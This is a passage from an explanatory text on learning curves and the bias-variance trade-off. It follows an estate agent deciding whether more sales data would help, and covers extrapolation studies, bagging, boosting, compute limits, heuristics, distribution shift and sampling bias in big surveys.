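If each measurement is uncertain by about 0.3, the agent can't tell from the test errors alone which curve is right. Unless the flexible learner's bias rises with more data, the variance estimate means its limit can't be above 14.7, which rules out the last curve. But a limit of exactly 14.7 would put the crossover near 66,000 sales, so the plausible range for the crossover is still wide.

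The agent should try averaging before buying anything. The average of the four flexible models has a quarter of the variance of a single one, so its expected error is 14.7 + 2.0 = 16.7. That is lower than the 18.6 for one flexible model trained on all 8,000 sales, and close to the simple learner's 16.3.

### How well do learning curves extrapolate?

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) tested extrapolation on image tasks. They fitted four formulas to the accuracy of networks trained on part of the data, then compared the predictions with the accuracy of networks trained on larger parts. The table gives the typical prediction error on ImageNet in percentage points.

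| Share of data used for the fit | Power law | Arctangent | Logarithm | Algebraic root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.9 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 60.1 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

A formula that predicts accuracy well can still give a poor estimate of how much data is needed. In one case, reaching 67% accuracy took 900,000 images. Formulas fitted to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within one to six percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Learning curves are nearly flat at large data sizes, so a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a large error in the estimated amount of data.

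Each formula nearly always erred in the same direction, so using several together can give a rough range for the amount of data needed. Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting after each. They also add a correction learned from earlier tasks, because the power law and two of the other formulas tend to underestimate the data needed. For the estate agent, this would mean buying records of perhaps 8,000 more sales before committing to 60,000.

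In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) compared 16 formulas on the learning curves of 20 classifiers across 246 data sets. Formulas with four adjustable constants extrapolated best overall, but when 80% of the data was already in use, the most accurate forecast was that the error would stay the same. *Extrapolating Learning Curves* reports that simple formulas did better than a neural network designed for the task.

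Predicting which of two learners will have the lower error with more data is harder than predicting one learner's error. Yan and colleagues note that fitted curves often do no better at this than choosing whichever learner is ahead at the largest size measured, and cite Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn (2024), *Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods Across Extrapolation Settings*, among their evidence. By that rule, the estate agent would choose the simple learner and might be wrong. Mohr and colleagues' data help somewhat, because gradient boosting and random forests often started behind and finished ahead, while the perceptron hardly ever did.

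The shape of the learning curve also matters. Yan and colleagues found that a power law's squared fitting error was typically more than ten times larger on curves that rose somewhere than on curves that only fell. In the final version of their study, which adds newer learners, they report ill-behaved curves on 1.5% of data sets for the boosting program CatBoost but on 74.3% for TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. Bad tuning can also cause a strange curve, and *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) treats a poor fit, or an exponent far from −0.5, as a sign of badly chosen settings.

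Medical researchers face the same problem when they plan how many patients to recruit. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) says that extrapolation from pilot data varies in accuracy, and cites better results from adding similar patients from other sources.

### Regularisation, bagging and boosting

The choice is rarely between one simple learner and one flexible learner, because several tools move a learner part of the way.

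Regularisation, including the soft preferences discussed earlier, lowers variance and usually raises bias. Developers normally choose its strength by cross-validation.

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same learner on many bootstrap samples and averages the predictions. If each of $k$ models has variance $v$, and any two of them have correlation $r$, the average has variance

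$$v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term, because models trained on samples of the same data share some of their errors. Random forests reduce $r$ by restricting each split in a tree to a random selection of the inputs, which slightly increases bias. Averaging leaves bias roughly unchanged, so bagging does little for a stable learner such as logistic regression.

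Suppose the flexible learner's variance with all 8,000 sales is 5, and the agent averages 50 bagged models with a correlation of 0.3. If each bagged model is as good as the original, the variance falls to about 1.6 and the error drops from 18.6 to 15.2. In practice each would be a little worse, because bootstrap samples leave out some examples. Even so, the flexible learner would probably overtake the simple one without any new data.

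Boosting, which adds models in sequence to correct the remaining errors, mainly reduces bias. Suppose each round fits a tenth of the remaining pattern and a tenth of the remaining noise. After $m$ rounds, the squared bias is $0.9^{2m}$ times its starting value, and the variance is $(1-0.9^m)^2$ times that of a complete fit.

| Rounds | Squared bias, share of starting value | Variance, share of a complete fit |
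|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 1% |
| 10 | 12% | 42% |
| 50 | 0.003% | 99% |

The best number of rounds grows with the number of training examples. If the variance of a complete fit would be half the starting squared bias, about 10 rounds are best. With 100 times as many examples, that variance is a hundredth as large, and about 50 rounds are best.

### When time runs out before data

A developer with more data than the computer can process has a different problem. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet split the excess error into three parts:

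$$\text{excess error} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{optimisation error}.$$

The optimisation error comes from stopping before the learner has found the best fit to its training data. When examples are scarce, there is usually time to make it negligible, which leaves the familiar trade-off between the other two parts of the error. When time is scarce, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes choosing the model class, the number of examples and the optimisation accuracy together. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) notes that a larger data set reduces estimation error but will probably require more computation to reach the same optimisation error.

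Suppose a computer has time to process a million examples, counting repeats, and the learner trains on $n$ distinct examples. The estimation error is $3/n$. The optimisation error starts at 1 and halves with each full pass through the $n$ examples.

| Examples used | Passes | Estimation error (× 10⁻⁵) | Optimisation error (× 10⁻⁵) | Total (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
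| 100,000 | 10 | 3.0 | 98 | 101 |
| 56,000 | 18 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 15 | 0.0 | 15 |

With this method, the developer gets the best result by ignoring about 94% of the examples. Stochastic gradient descent avoids this problem by adjusting the model after every example instead of after every pass. It approaches the exact best fit to a given training set slowly, but its error can fall in proportion to one over the number of examples processed. Even if that error were four times the estimation error, a single pass through a million examples would leave an error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Bottou and Bousquet concluded that a poor optimiser can be the better choice for learning when time is the limit. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) frames the decision as whether to use the next step on a new example or on one the learner has already seen.

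A limit on training time can also favour simple learners. Suppose the estate agent obtains 240,000 sales and the second curve in the earlier table is correct. The flexible learner would have the lower error if it could use them all. But if there is only time to train it on 24,000, its error is 16.8, while a simple learner that trains fast enough to use every sale reaches 16.0.

### The case for simple learners

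Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton defend simple rules in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), a paper about human judgement. One such rule, take-the-best, decides which of two cities is larger by checking clues one at a time, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. It starts with the clue that has been most reliable on its own and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. Another rule, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each option, weighting them equally. Across 20 real problems, tallying fitted the known cases worse than multiple regression but predicted new cases slightly better.

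One explanation for such results is variance. A rule that ignores the correlations between clues doesn't have to estimate them, and with few examples those estimates may add more error than they remove. On this view, people can judge well because their methods are biased.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love accept that simple rules such as tallying and take-the-best work, but dispute the reason. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018), they prove that both rules are limiting cases of Bayesian learners whose prior assumptions are infinitely strong. Weakening the prior produces a continuous range of learners, with a simple rule at one end and ordinary regression at the other. In all their simulations, a learner between the two ends did best. They conclude that reducing the weight of uncertain information is better than ignoring it, and that the rules succeed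 because the assumptions built into them roughly match the environment.

The reply weakens the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. There is still a practical case for simple rules, because the intermediate learner requires someone to choose the strength of the prior and do the calculation. The estate agent might reasonably accept an error of 16.3 instead of 15.2 for a formula that clients can check and that needs only a few facts about each flat. The same gap may justify the flexible learner if wrong prices cost enough, but a learning curve does not measure that cost.

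### When more rows add little information

Correlated rows can carry far less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 10,000 sales come from 100 buildings with 100 flats each, and the outcomes within a building have a correlation of 0.2. When estimating an average from groups of $m$ examples with correlation $r$ within each group, the correlation multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)r$. Here that factor is 20.8, so the 10,000 sales are worth about 480 independent ones. The agent should also keep each building entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise, a flexible learner can score well by recognising buildings it has already seen.

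Populations also change. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained learners on up to about ten million rows for eight tasks, including forecasting weather and predicting flight delays. They tested each learner on data from the same source as the training set and on shifted data, which for seven of the tasks came from a later period.

More training data usually helped both on data from the original source and on shifted data. But across 95,700 neural networks of different sizes and settings, larger networks helped mainly on data from the original source, and the benefit grew with the training set. On shifted data, networks with about 100,000 parameters were usually as good as much larger ones. Choosing a network by its score on an ordinary test set, drawn from the original source, would therefore have favoured flexibility that was of little use once the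 data shifted.

The data used for tuning also mattered more as training sets grew. With around a million or more training examples, neural networks tuned on data from the original source could keep improving on that source while getting worse on the shifted data. This was clearest for weather, flight delays and restaurant cooking times. Gradient-boosted trees were less affected. Tuning on data closer to the test period generally kept the error on shifted data stable or falling, so developers should reserve some of their most recent examples for tuning.

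In a harsher test, Rubachev and colleagues trained models on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested them on flights from 2024. They also gave TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained table model, examples from 2023. The newer examples helped, but its predictions still got worse as the researchers added more flights from 2020. A neural network that used the 2023 flights only for tuning was more stable.

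Skewed sampling can do even more damage, because it may leave no sign in the data. Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Let $R$ be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let $f$ be the share of the population in the sample. The sample average of $Y$ differs from the population average by the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. Since $R$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, the error is

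$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ extremely close to zero. If people with one outcome are more willing to respond, $\rho$ need not shrink as the sample grows, and the error stays large until the sample covers much of the population.

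Valerie Bradley and colleagues applied this formula to US vaccination surveys in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, but in May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave overestimated it by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of 10 people.

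A tiny correlation is enough to cause a large error. The Facebook survey reached about one adult in a thousand, so the square root in Meng's formula is about 32. With a standard deviation of about 0.5, a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points.

A flexible learner can't correct such an error. Suppose 60% of a certain group is vaccinated, and vaccinated people are twice as likely to respond. Then 75% of the group's respondents are vaccinated, and a learner trained on enough responses will predict 75%. A test set from the same survey won't reveal the error, because it has the same bias. Weighting works if the chance of responding depends only on recorded facts such as age, but both large surveys weighted their responses and still had large errors.

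A smaller, more careful sample can reveal the problem. An Axios–Ipsos survey had only about 1,000 responses per wave, but its organisers recruited a panel by random sampling and gave internet access to members who lacked it. Its estimates stayed much closer to the official vaccination figures.
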